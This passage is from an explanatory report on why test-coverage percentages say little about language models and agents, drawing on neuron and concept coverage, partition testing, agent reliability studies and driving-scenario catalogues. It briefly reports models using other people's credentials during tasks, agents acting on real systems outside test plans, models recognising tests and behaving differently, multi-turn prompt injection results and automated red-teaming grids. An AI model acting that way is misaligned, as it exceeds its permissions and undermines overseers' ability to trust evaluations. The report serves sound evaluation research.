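Uniformity clearly fails for neuron coverage. With an activation threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 original inputs activated 100% of BERT's neurons, to the nearest tenth of a percent, and BERT classified all of them correctly. It then misclassified 5,000 slightly altered copies of the same inputs. Passing tests that activated these neurons therefore gave no assurance about other inputs that activated the same neurons.

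Neurons affect a model's behaviour, but whether a test activates a new neuron has little to do with whether the model gets the answer wrong, as the comparison with harmless changes shows.

### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a tester who learns that it stayed inactive has little idea what to test next. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to produce more readable units. It learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one concept, such as cooking times or palindromes, and an automatic method labels it.

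Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used these dictionaries to find out which concepts benchmarks leave out. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. For each question, they averaged a concept's activation over the tokens, then added up the averages for the whole benchmark. If A(b, c) is this total for concept c in benchmark b, the coverage of the concept is:

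χ(b, c) = A(b, c) / (mean of A(b, c′) over all concepts c′ in the dictionary)

If a dictionary had three concepts with totals of 6, 3 and 0, the mean would be 3 and their scores would be 2, 1 and 0. A score of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept. Bohacek and colleagues then averaged each concept's scores over all the benchmarks in a suite and called a concept missing if that average was practically zero.

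Ten benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and bias, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, together missed only 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. A developer could therefore report 99% concept coverage, even though all but one of the benchmarks individually missed at least 30% of the concepts, and most concepts had low scores even in the combined suite. Discussions of English football were among the most active concepts, while "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which matters much more to most users of a chat assistant, was among those missing.

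The dictionary is finite and exists before the tests, but its creators choose its size. Llama's dictionary had 2.8 times as many concepts as that of Gemma 2 2B, another model in the study, and divided similar topics more finely. Bohacek and colleagues found similar broad themes with both, but no exact match between individual concepts. The dictionaries also contain near-duplicates and low-quality entries, and a concept that the autoencoder never learned cannot show up as a gap in coverage.

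A concept is also too broad for one test to cover. "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" is a single concept, but a model may refuse one such request and comply with another. A benchmark can activate a concept without testing the matching ability. Text about photo editing activated a concept for adjusting image contrast in Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot process images. Bohacek and colleagues therefore warn that activating a concept does not show that the model has the matching capability.

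The evidence of relevance is better for concepts than for neurons. Bohacek and colleagues also computed the model's average benchmark score for each concept, giving more weight to questions in which the concept was more active. These averages varied widely. They were high for concepts related to programming and helpfulness, and low for those related to polite refusals and dates. This suggests that the dictionary can help locate the model's weaknesses. However, a concept may also have a low average because it happens to appear in the hardest questions, and the method does not correct for this.

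### Choosing the next test

The best defence of these measures is that they help testers diversify a suite, even if the percentage means little. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied sample of texts when there isn't enough money to label them all. A tester can do this without knowing what 60% coverage means, because they only need to compare suites for the same model with the same settings.

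Coverage can also guide the creation of new tests. Ren and colleagues randomly altered texts for a classification task, and 1,589 of 10,000 altered texts made the model give a wrong answer. When they kept texts that raised neuron coverage as starting points for further changes, the number rose only to 1,604. Using neuron coverage together with the two boundary criteria raised it to 2,045. This is a useful gain of about 29% over random changes for the same number of texts, although calculating coverage also takes time.

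Another advantage of concepts is that their labels suggest what tests to write. Bohacek and colleagues found that compilers and computer security were among the least represented concepts in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. This fits the benchmark's contents, since none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. Its developers could fill that gap by adding tasks on those topics. They would still have to decide which gaps matter, because most concepts are irrelevant to a given benchmark. When a language model judged Llama's concepts one by one, it rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of them as relevant, depending on the benchmark.

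## Grouping the inputs of language models and agents

A tester who can't get a useful denominator from a language model's internals can count its inputs instead. Nobody could test all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and even very short texts are too numerous to test. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, estimate that the words in one English dictionary form around 10¹⁶ three-word combinations, while MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, contains 15,908 questions. Excluding nonsensical combinations would shrink the total, but Ashoff and Rodu point out that nonsensical inputs can also lead a model to produce undesirable output.

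### An adder and an opinion poll

A small number of tests may be informative even though nobody can test every prompt. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, but engineers can still check it. The simplest design is a chain of 64 identical blocks. Each block adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous block, so it has only eight possible inputs. Eight well-chosen additions, some with a carry fed into the first block, are enough to test every block on all eight inputs. If every block gives the right output for each input and passes its carry to the next block, the circuit adds any two 64-bit numbers correctly, for the same reason that column addition on paper works for numbers of any length.

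This reasoning depends on the engineer knowing from the design that the blocks have no memory and no other inputs. A sealed box that adds correctly except for a single pair of numbers would almost certainly pass those eight tests, and a billion random ones as well. The developer of a language model has all of its weights, but nobody knows how to divide the calculation into small blocks whose individual checks add up to a guarantee for every prompt.

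Pollsters manage without knowing how voters make up their minds. If they ask n people at random out of N voters, and a party's true share is p, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

A random poll of 1,000 voters that finds 50% support has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, whether the country has five million voters or 300 million. In a town of 10,000 voters, the margin is 2.9 points. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would likewise estimate a model's failure rate about equally well whether it was drawn from a million prompts or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. But the pollster needs a defined population to draw from, and can't tell from the poll how any particular voter will vote.

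The adder gives a stronger result because its inputs fall into equivalence classes. All additions that give a block the same three digits test that block in the same way. Testing one prompt per group could justify a conclusion about every prompt only if the prompts in each group were equivalent in this way.

### Partition testing

In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into groups and runs at least one test from each. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, described the kind of group for which one test is enough. A group S is revealing if a failure on any member means failure on all of them:

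x fails for some x in S ⇒ x fails for every x in S

This is the uniformity assumption turned around. If a group is revealing, a single pass rules out failures anywhere in it.

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed building such groups by overlaying two divisions of the inputs. The first uses the specification to group inputs that the program should treat alike, and the second uses the code to group inputs that follow the same path through it. They didn't expect a tester to find groups that reveal every conceivable error, so they aimed for groups that reveal particular errors the tester has in mind. Neither division is available for a general-purpose model, because it has no specification that lists the cases and nearly every prompt runs the same code.

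Hamlet and Taylor (1990) questioned the value of groups even for ordinary software, in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. They compared partition testing with random tests that ignore the groups. If a share θ of all inputs fails, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. One test from each of k groups, with failure rates θ₁ to θₖ, finds one with probability 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θₖ). Suppose 1% of all inputs fail and a tester can afford ten tests, one for each of ten groups:

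| Where the failures are | One test per group | Ten random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, so 1% of each group fails | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All in one of ten equal groups, so 10% of that group fails | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| In a small group of their own, so 100% of that group fails | 100% | 9.6% |

The groups don't help in the first case and barely help in the second. They help a great deal only if the tester has separated the failing inputs from the rest. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has little advantage over random testing unless some groups have a much higher failure rate than others.

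Groups are still useful. A tester who suspects that a model handles dates badly can put prompts with dates in their own group and test it heavily. But readers of a report that the tests covered all ten groups can't tell which row of the table applies.

### The same prompt again

Even a group that contains a single prompt may not be uniform, because responses vary by chance.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents based on 15 models, the newest from May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same nominal conditions. An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is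 the share of its attempts at a task that succeeded.

A task contributes 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks and scores 1, while the other succeeds in three of the five attempts at every task and scores 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Where possible, the researchers had set the models to pick the most probable token every time, which removes deliberate randomness. The remaining variation can come from rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Some may also come from outside the model, because GAIA uses the live web and the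 simulated customer in τ-bench can phrase things differently on each attempt.

The same research group described an earlier version of the study, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They contrast an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. A developer can work out what the tasks in a fixed set have in common and treat them as a group, but there is no such group to find when the failures vary from run to run.

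A tester can allow for chance by weakening the uniformity assumption, so that all prompts in a group have the same probability of failure instead of the same result. But a single pass would then be much weaker evidence about the group. An agent that fails a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row. Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing agents against criteria such as success on at least 95% of runs.

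### Rewording and reformatting

Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words are the most natural candidates for an equivalence class. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five new versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided the agent's success rate on the new versions by its rate on the originals and capped the result at 1.

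Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but it caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, so a slight misreading has a limited effect. An agent searching the whole web may start with a different query and move further from the answer with each step.

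A ratio of average success rates is a lenient test of uniformity because changes on individual tasks can cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks as originally worded and 60 after rewording, but solves only 45 of them both times. The ratio is 1, although 30 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. Some of those tasks would have changed without rewording, since results vary between identical runs. To find out whether two wordings are equivalent, a tester has to run both several times and compare the results task by task.

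It can also be difficult to decide which prompts mean the same thing. In one example from the study, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris. The answer is the same, but the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. If it succeeds only on the reworded version, the reason may be the change in wording or the easier task.

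Format changes did much less harm. Rabanser and colleagues renamed and restructured the fields in the data that tools returned, and rewrote dates and times so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". Most models scored close to the maximum.

The agents also did well when tools failed, but that test was mild. The software around each tool triggered a fault in 20% of calls, then retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiment followed the printed procedure, the agent received a faulty result in only 2.1% of calls. An agent that made 20 calls would receive at least one in about a third of its runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe their changes as a limited slice of what agents encounter. They did not include new versions of a tool or reorganised databases.

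Seemingly minor choices also matter in safety tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers. A tester who groups "questions about dangerous chemicals" together may therefore get a different result for that group just by reordering the answers.

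### Longer conversations and other interfaces

The main concern in Anthropic's paper is that single-prompt tests miss failures that develop over a conversation. As Ryan quotes it, a model that "handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In one of the paper's examples, reported by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question can look harmless, so a tester who judges them separately may give the model full marks.

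Anthropic's proposed method uses a second model to play the user. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Because the simulated user responds to the tested model's answers, the conversation can go differently each time, and the tester can't list the later messages in advance.

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by the technology company Cisco. The share of attempts that got a model to misbehave ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for 30,090 single prompts, and from 7.89% to 88.30% for 1,456 conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share was 2.7% for single prompts and 24.7% for conversations.

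Part of that rise could occur because a conversation gives the attacker several chances. The conversations averaged 4.8 prompts, and 4.8 independent chances of 2.7% would add up to about 12%, roughly half the observed rate. Extra chances cannot explain the results for Amazon's Nova Micro, whose rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. A single-prompt result therefore did not predict the size or direction of the change, and the models ranked differently in the two kinds of test.

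A model's behavior also depends on its settings and interface. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of the conversations, from 88.3% to 43.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, some kinds of misuse occurred when the model operated a graphical interface but were absent or much rarer in text chat. A tester who grouped prompts by topic would have missed this difference, because the harmful requests can be the same in both interfaces.

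### An agent's situation

An agent's context includes more than the user's words. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The folder may be a spare copy or the only copy, and the agent may or may not have permission to delete files. Another agent may be editing one of the files, and the backup service may be down. Four such yes-or-no differences give 16 possible situations for the same prompt, and ten give 1,024.

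Some of these differences never appear in the conversation. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", and the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also says that testing an agent means testing the model and its harness together, so a result for one harness may not apply to the same model in another.

The agent's own actions then determine what it encounters next. The probability of a trajectory is a product:

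P(trajectory) = P(task) × the product over all steps of P(action | history) × P(result | history, action)

Users determine how likely each task is, the model determines how likely each action is, and the tools and other parts of the environment determine how likely each result is. If a developer replaces the model, the probability of every later situation can change, even if users ask for the same things.

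For example, suppose the agent finds that a project file is locked. One model asks the user for help, and its next input is the user's reply. Another looks for a password in a different folder, and its next input may be somebody's private notes. Thorough tests of the first model would never include a situation in which the agent has a stranger's password. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports similar behavior in the company's automated audits, which found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks.

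The list of situations an agent can encounter therefore depends on the agent, whereas every 64-bit adder has the same 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of numbers. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, so there is "no fixed demand distribution" from which to calculate a failure rate. A closed test environment can limit these situations, but in some evaluations in 2026 agents acted on real systems outside the test plan.

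### Tool coverage

Suppose an agent has ten tools and makes exactly 20 calls. It could call the tools in 10²⁰ different sequences, and testing all of them at a million per second would take about three million years. If each tool also accepted 100 different arguments, such as file names or search terms, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of calls. Neither number includes the different results each call could return.

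A tester can avoid these numbers by counting something smaller. The simplest option is tool coverage, the measure from *AgentAssay* that counts which tools the tests invoked. The next steps up would be to count which tool directly follows which, or every run of three tools. With ten tools, the alternatives look like this:

| What the tester counts | Number of items | Fewest 20-call trajectories that could cover them all |
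|---|---|---|
| Tools | 10 | 1 |
| Two tools in a row | 100 | 6 |
| Three tools in a row | 1,000 | 56 |
| Complete orders of 20 calls | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

A single trajectory can thus reach 100% tool coverage while testing only one of 10²⁰ possible orders of tool calls. Tool coverage is useful for finding a tool that no test has used, perhaps because the agent fails to call it when it should.

With ordinary software, a tester could easily achieve the numbers in the last column by writing a script that makes the calls in any order, much as combinatorial testing sets every option. But a tester gives an agent a task, and the agent chooses the tools. Some sequences, such as booking the same flight 20 times, may never occur whatever the task is, and nobody can say exactly which. This is the same problem as unreachable code, but on a far larger scale and with no source code that a programmer could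 read to identify those sequences.

The order of calls also varies between runs. Rabanser and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same task by how often the agent used each type of action and by the sequence of actions. If one attempt goes "search, read, write" and another "read, search, write", the frequencies match, but two of the three positions differ, so the sequences have a similarity of only one third. The agents scored much higher for frequencies than for sequences. Tool coverage is therefore likely to be fairly stable from run to run, partly because it doesn't depend on the order of calls, which changes most.

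The order can matter even if the outcome doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but never verifies the customer's identity. The caller is the right person, so the final database state is correct, but a stranger who guessed the booking reference could have made the same change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring an agent's reliability over the entire trajectory instead of only the final result.

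Testers can also group trajectories by what the agent did instead of what it received. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coverage of behaviour clusters, capabilities or failure types may be more informative than coverage of inputs. Such groups could be closer to what a tester cares about. However, if a tester finds clusters by looking at test results, behaviour that no test triggered has no cluster, just as a list of drinks compiled from the test log omits any drink that was not in a test. A list of failure types can be written before the tests, but it contains only failures that somebody has thought of.

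### How far models generalise

Defenders of grouping can reply that training makes a language model respond to what a text means, rather than give an arbitrary answer to each of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. A model that treated similar requests in unrelated ways would be useless. Similar prompts should therefore usually get similar treatment, and a tester can use this without being able to prove it.

The data support much of this reply. Changing the format hardly affected most of the agents, and rewording did little harm to the leading models on τ-bench. Test results also generalise to real use, at least to some degree. OpenAI found that models that scored better on one of its tests tended to behave better in production. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has made a claim that covers a very broad range of situations. He said in NPR's *This is how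 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

Yet Mallen also said it is very difficult to make sure that results hold outside the test settings. In the OpenAI study, some models often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure. They respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. Other models or tests could produce the opposite error, making a model look better than it is. A tester's prompts and a user's prompts may therefore fall into different groups only because the model recognises the test, for instance from inconsistencies in simulated tool results.

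The reply also requires less consistency across wordings than a coverage percentage does. Suppose 99% of the possible wordings of a request lead to the same result as the one the tester tried. If a million people each phrase the request in their own way, 10,000 still get a different result. This may not matter for a recipe. If the request goes to an agent that can delete files, though, the tester would want to know what those 10,000 wordings have in common, and a pass on one wording doesn't help the tester learn that.

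Small random changes are also the easiest test of generalisation. Ashoff and Rodu note that HELM's creators considered the typos and similar changes in this large collection of language model tests to measure only "local robustness". HELM's creators judged it infeasible to generate enough changes to approximate the worst case. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, and a user in a long conversation can reach one by accident.

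On current evidence, groups are easiest to defend for an agent with a narrow job and few possible actions, such as changing airline bookings. Even then, the tester should run several wordings from each group several times and report the group's failure rate instead of marking the group as covered. The grouping may also have to change with the model, because prompts that are equally easy for one model can vary in difficulty for its successor. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes how the ranking of agents can depend on the sample of tasks, because an agent may be better at some tasks and worse at others.

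## Scenario coverage in driving and scenario lists for language models

Engineers who test automated cars also face more situations than they could list. They limit where the car may drive, then group what can happen there into scenarios, such as a lane change or a traffic jam. Testers of language models have lists of scenarios too, but usually no such limits.

### From a design domain to a single test

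An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to work. For example, a developer might limit a car to motorways in dry weather and daylight. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) quotes the standard definition, which allows restrictions on the environment, the location, the time of day and features of the road or traffic. The denominator for test coverage includes only conditions within the domain, so the developer doesn't have to test the motorway car on mountain tracks.

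*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of detail for describing what can happen inside the domain. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity that can vary, such as a gap of 5 to 55 metres. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, so that a simulator or a test driver can run it. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so a single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones.

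The boundaries between scenario levels vary by source. *KPI-Models based Validation* (Koegeler and Leitner, 2019) gives "Cut in" as a functional scenario and "Cut in from left behind" as a logical one, although the second has no ranges. A tester who counts logical scenarios instead of functional ones would have at least two items here instead of one, since cars can also cut in from the right.

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as a working camera mistaking a white lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and discover as many unknown ones as they can. But nobody can count the unknown scenarios, so a coverage percentage can only be a share of the known ones. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023)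 notes that the standard requires scenario-based testing but suggests no practical way to do it effectively and efficiently. According to the paper, existing methods generally produce either broad test suites that may miss unusual cases or focused suites that find faults but contain less variety.

### Coverage of one manoeuvre

Suppose an automated car is driving in its lane when a slower car cuts in ahead of it. The tester chooses three quantities and divides each into bins:

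- the gap between the cars, from 5 to 55 metres, in five bins of 10 metres
- the closing speed, from 0 to 40 km/h, in four bins of 10 km/h
- the duration of the lane change, from 2 to 7 seconds, in five bins of one second

That makes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 cells. If the tester runs 80 tests, each in a different cell, coverage is 80%. The same 80 tests give very different percentages with other bins:

| Bins (gap × speed × duration) | Cells | Cells tested | Coverage |
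|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 × 4 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 10 × 8 × 10 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 50 × 40 × 50 | 100,000 | 80 | 0.08% |

Physics can help to choose between them. Suppose the automated car reacts after half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the other car keeps a steady speed. At a closing speed of v metres per second, the automated car avoids a collision only if the gap in metres is larger than:

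0.5v + v²/16

That is 8.5 metres at a closing speed of 30 km/h and 13.3 metres at 40 km/h. A cell with gaps of 5 to 15 metres and closing speeds of 30 to 40 km/h therefore contains both safe cut-ins and crashes. The car passes a test at 15 metres and 30 km/h but crashes at 5 metres and 40 km/h.

Testers can also use the formula to choose a better test for each cell, the one with the shortest gap and the highest closing speed. A longer gap or a lower closing speed only makes braking easier, so a car that copes with this test should cope with the rest of the cell. This gives the uniformity assumption a physical basis. Nobody has a comparable formula that ranks the prompts in a group from easiest to hardest for a language model.

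The braking formula applies only once a car has recognised something to brake for, which depends on the machine-learning systems that interpret its sensor data. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that scenario-based testing often assumes smoothness, meaning that small changes to a scenario have small effects. They doubt this holds for these systems, which can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input.

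Weighting the cells by how often they occur in traffic would not solve the problem. Neurohr and colleagues note that this approach assumes common scenarios are the relevant ones, although unlikely combinations can be critical. In the example, the crashes all happen at short gaps and high closing speeds, which most drivers try to avoid. Menzel and colleagues had already observed that the available techniques for picking values, such as testing boundaries and combinations, generate tests systematically but provide no way to determine meaningful coverage.

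### The search for missing scenario types

A tester who covered cut-ins perfectly could still have forgotten some other type of scenario. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat checking for missing types as a coupon collector's problem. The classic version is to work out how many football stickers a fan has to buy to own at least one of every player. Here, each recorded traffic scenario is a sticker and each scenario type is a player.

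Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary type that nobody has discovered yet, with a probability of p. They then simulate how many recordings it takes to see every type at least once, including the imaginary one, with a chosen certainty τ. If the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, a short formula gives almost the same answer. The probability of missing it in S independent recordings is (1 − p)ˢ. Setting this equal to 1 − τ gives:

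S = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and τ = 95%, S is about 2,995. The simulation for a catalogue of 15 types gave 2,991.

In one example, a developer has 50,000 motorway recordings that fall into 45 types. The developer needs 46,561 recordings to be 99% certain of seeing every type with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and so can stop collecting. For types ten times rarer, the developer would need 512,982. Hauer and colleagues conclude there is a 99% probability that no undiscovered type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more exists, but the calculation shows only that such a type, if it existed, would have appeared with 99% probability. A type with a probability of 1 in 20,000 could also be missing, and a fleet that meets a million scenarios a day would encounter it about 50 times daily.

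The method assumes that the recordings are independent and come from everywhere the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains. Their experiments are also a weak test of the method, because three of the four distributions they used are fictional. The fourth is based on real driving data from the US Department of Transportation, but the researchers who derived it had sorted the data into six types they defined by hand, so they could not have discovered a seventh.

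In the motorway experiments, the number of types in the catalogue hardly affected the result. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found otherwise with real traffic. They used highD, a public collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table compares the number of recordings needed for 95% certainty:

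| Catalogue | If p = 0.001 | If p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 types, fictional | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| 45 types, fictional | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| 64 categories, real traffic | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 categories, real traffic | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 categories, real traffic | 35,773 | 39,144 |

Dividing scenes more finely creates rarer categories, which take longer to find. The network learned its categories from 9,841 scenes. For p = 0.001, that is more than twice as many scenes as a catalogue of 64 categories needs, but less than a third of what a catalogue of 253 needs. The same recordings are therefore complete or incomplete depending on the number of categories, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose that number.

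Their sample sizes are only approximate. The method called for trillions of simulations, but they ran 100,000. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, unlike on real motorways.

### Ten categories and 100% coverage

De Gelder and colleagues analysed the same motorway recordings using ten categories that they described in words. They found more than 200,000 scenarios, including 2,992 cut-ins. Following earlier work, they wanted measures that yield a percentage and can reach 100% in practice. This ruled out counting kilometres or concrete scenarios, because neither has an upper limit.

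One of their measures combines the ten categories with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", which makes 180 pairs. A pair counts in full once the data contain n matching scenarios, and in part before that:

Coverage(n) = (sum over all pairs of min(n, number of matching scenarios)) / (180 × n)

Coverage was 100% with n = 10. For the cut-ins alone, their counts give 100% with n = 100 and 91% with n = 1,000. The choice of n matters because ten examples may be too few to show how much cut-ins next to a truck vary.

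Another measure is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. During the rest, other vehicles were either absent or doing nothing on the list. De Gelder and colleagues point out that coverage would rise to 100% if the list added the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car under test), or if the whole list were replaced with two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road".

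The 75% was more useful than the 100% because it led them to find out what was happening in the uncovered time. They also note that adding categories helps account for more of the recorded time but makes high tag coverage harder to achieve, because the new categories may contain few scenarios.

It is still easier to argue that a catalogue of scenarios is complete for driving than for language. The design domain excludes most of the world, vehicles can accelerate and brake only so hard, and a drone can record every vehicle on a stretch of road. Hungar (2021), in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, derives all potentially relevant concrete tests from a finite number of logical scenarios. But Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated that the required number of scenarios was around ten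 times what testers could feasibly simulate, though they thought other methods could help close the gap. They also listed the availability of representative catalogues as a remaining challenge.

A complete catalogue of scenario types doesn't guarantee a good test for each one. Hauer and colleagues describe a recorded situation in which one version of a driving system changes lanes too close to another car. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recording does not test its lane changes. They therefore recommend generating new, extreme tests for each version of the system.

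Catalogues also go out of date when, as Neurohr and colleagues note, new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change and human drivers adapt to automated cars. A design domain describes where a car is meant to work, which may differ from where it drives. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how well the two match.

### HELM's grid

A general-purpose language model usually has no operational design domain. Its developer may prohibit certain uses, but the prohibitions do not specify which other uses people will find for it.

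In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to organise this open range of uses into scenarios, each combining a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news in English. They chose 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, and measured 98 of the 112 resulting pairs, or 87.5%.

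The HELM paper reports that researchers had previously evaluated the 30 models in its study on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems with specific models accounted for the remainder. Of the 480 possible combinations of 30 models and 16 scenarios, the number tested rose from about 86 to about 461.

This made models easier to compare. Two major models had no dataset in common in their original evaluations, and some models had no public results at all. But the 96.0% is a share of 16 English-language scenarios that Liang and colleagues selected partly for feasibility. They acknowledged that nobody can consider every scenario that could apply to language models.

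Results within a tested cell can also vary widely. Liang and colleagues found that details of the prompt could change accuracy from 30% to 80% for the same model and scenario. Both results would count equally towards the 96.0%.

### Hazard lists and automated attacks

Safety benchmarks often start from a list of hazards instead of a list of uses. In 2024 MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, published a trial version of its safety benchmark with 13 hazard categories, seven of which had tests. Version 1.0, released later that year as AILuminate, had tests for all 12 categories on a revised list. Coverage of the list rose from 54% to 100%, partly because MLCommons tested more categories and partly because it shortened the list.

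AILuminate rates models by their responses, not by this kind of coverage. Its 12 categories, which include violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice, help testers check that a safety test hasn't skipped an obvious subject. However, none of them covers an agent that mistakenly deletes the only copy of a user's folder.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Some automated methods organise the search as a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Ten of each gives 100 cells. One language model writes attacks, another judges them, and the program keeps the most effective attack for each cell. This stops the search from repeating a single successful trick. Coverage is the share of cells the search has filled.

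The meaning of that share depends on what counts as filling a cell. If any attack of the right kind is enough, 90% coverage means the search tried 90 of the 100 combinations. If only a successful attack counts, 90% means the model misbehaved in 90 of them, so a safer model would have lower coverage. An empty cell could then mean either that the model resisted every attack of that kind or that the search ended too soon.

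### Benchmarks called "general"

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating any benchmark as a general measure. They argue that AI researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as stand-ins for foundational problems, and then widely take a record score as progress towards flexible, general AI. In their view, this framing has problems of construct validity, meaning that the test may not measure what people think it does.

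The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The last door is labelled "Everything Else" and leads outside. A tester could complete any list of scenarios by adding an "everything else" category, much as "no leading vehicle" would complete the coverage of motorway time. But even a thousand tests could not represent everything in that category.

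The objection applies to coverage because a developer can run every question in a "general" benchmark even if no one has listed what general ability includes. The result may still be informative if the questions are sampled from a defined population, but calling the benchmark "general" does not define that population.

### Coverage of a suite's own variance

A defender of benchmarks could reply that scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, so a few tests may represent many. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) expresses this as a percentage. It is a June 2026 preprint by a single independent author, and other researchers have not yet checked its results.

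Wang starts with a table of the correlations between benchmarks, Σ, calculated from the scores of many models. For a chosen subset of benchmarks T, coverage is:

coverage(T) = tr(P_T Σ) / tr(Σ)

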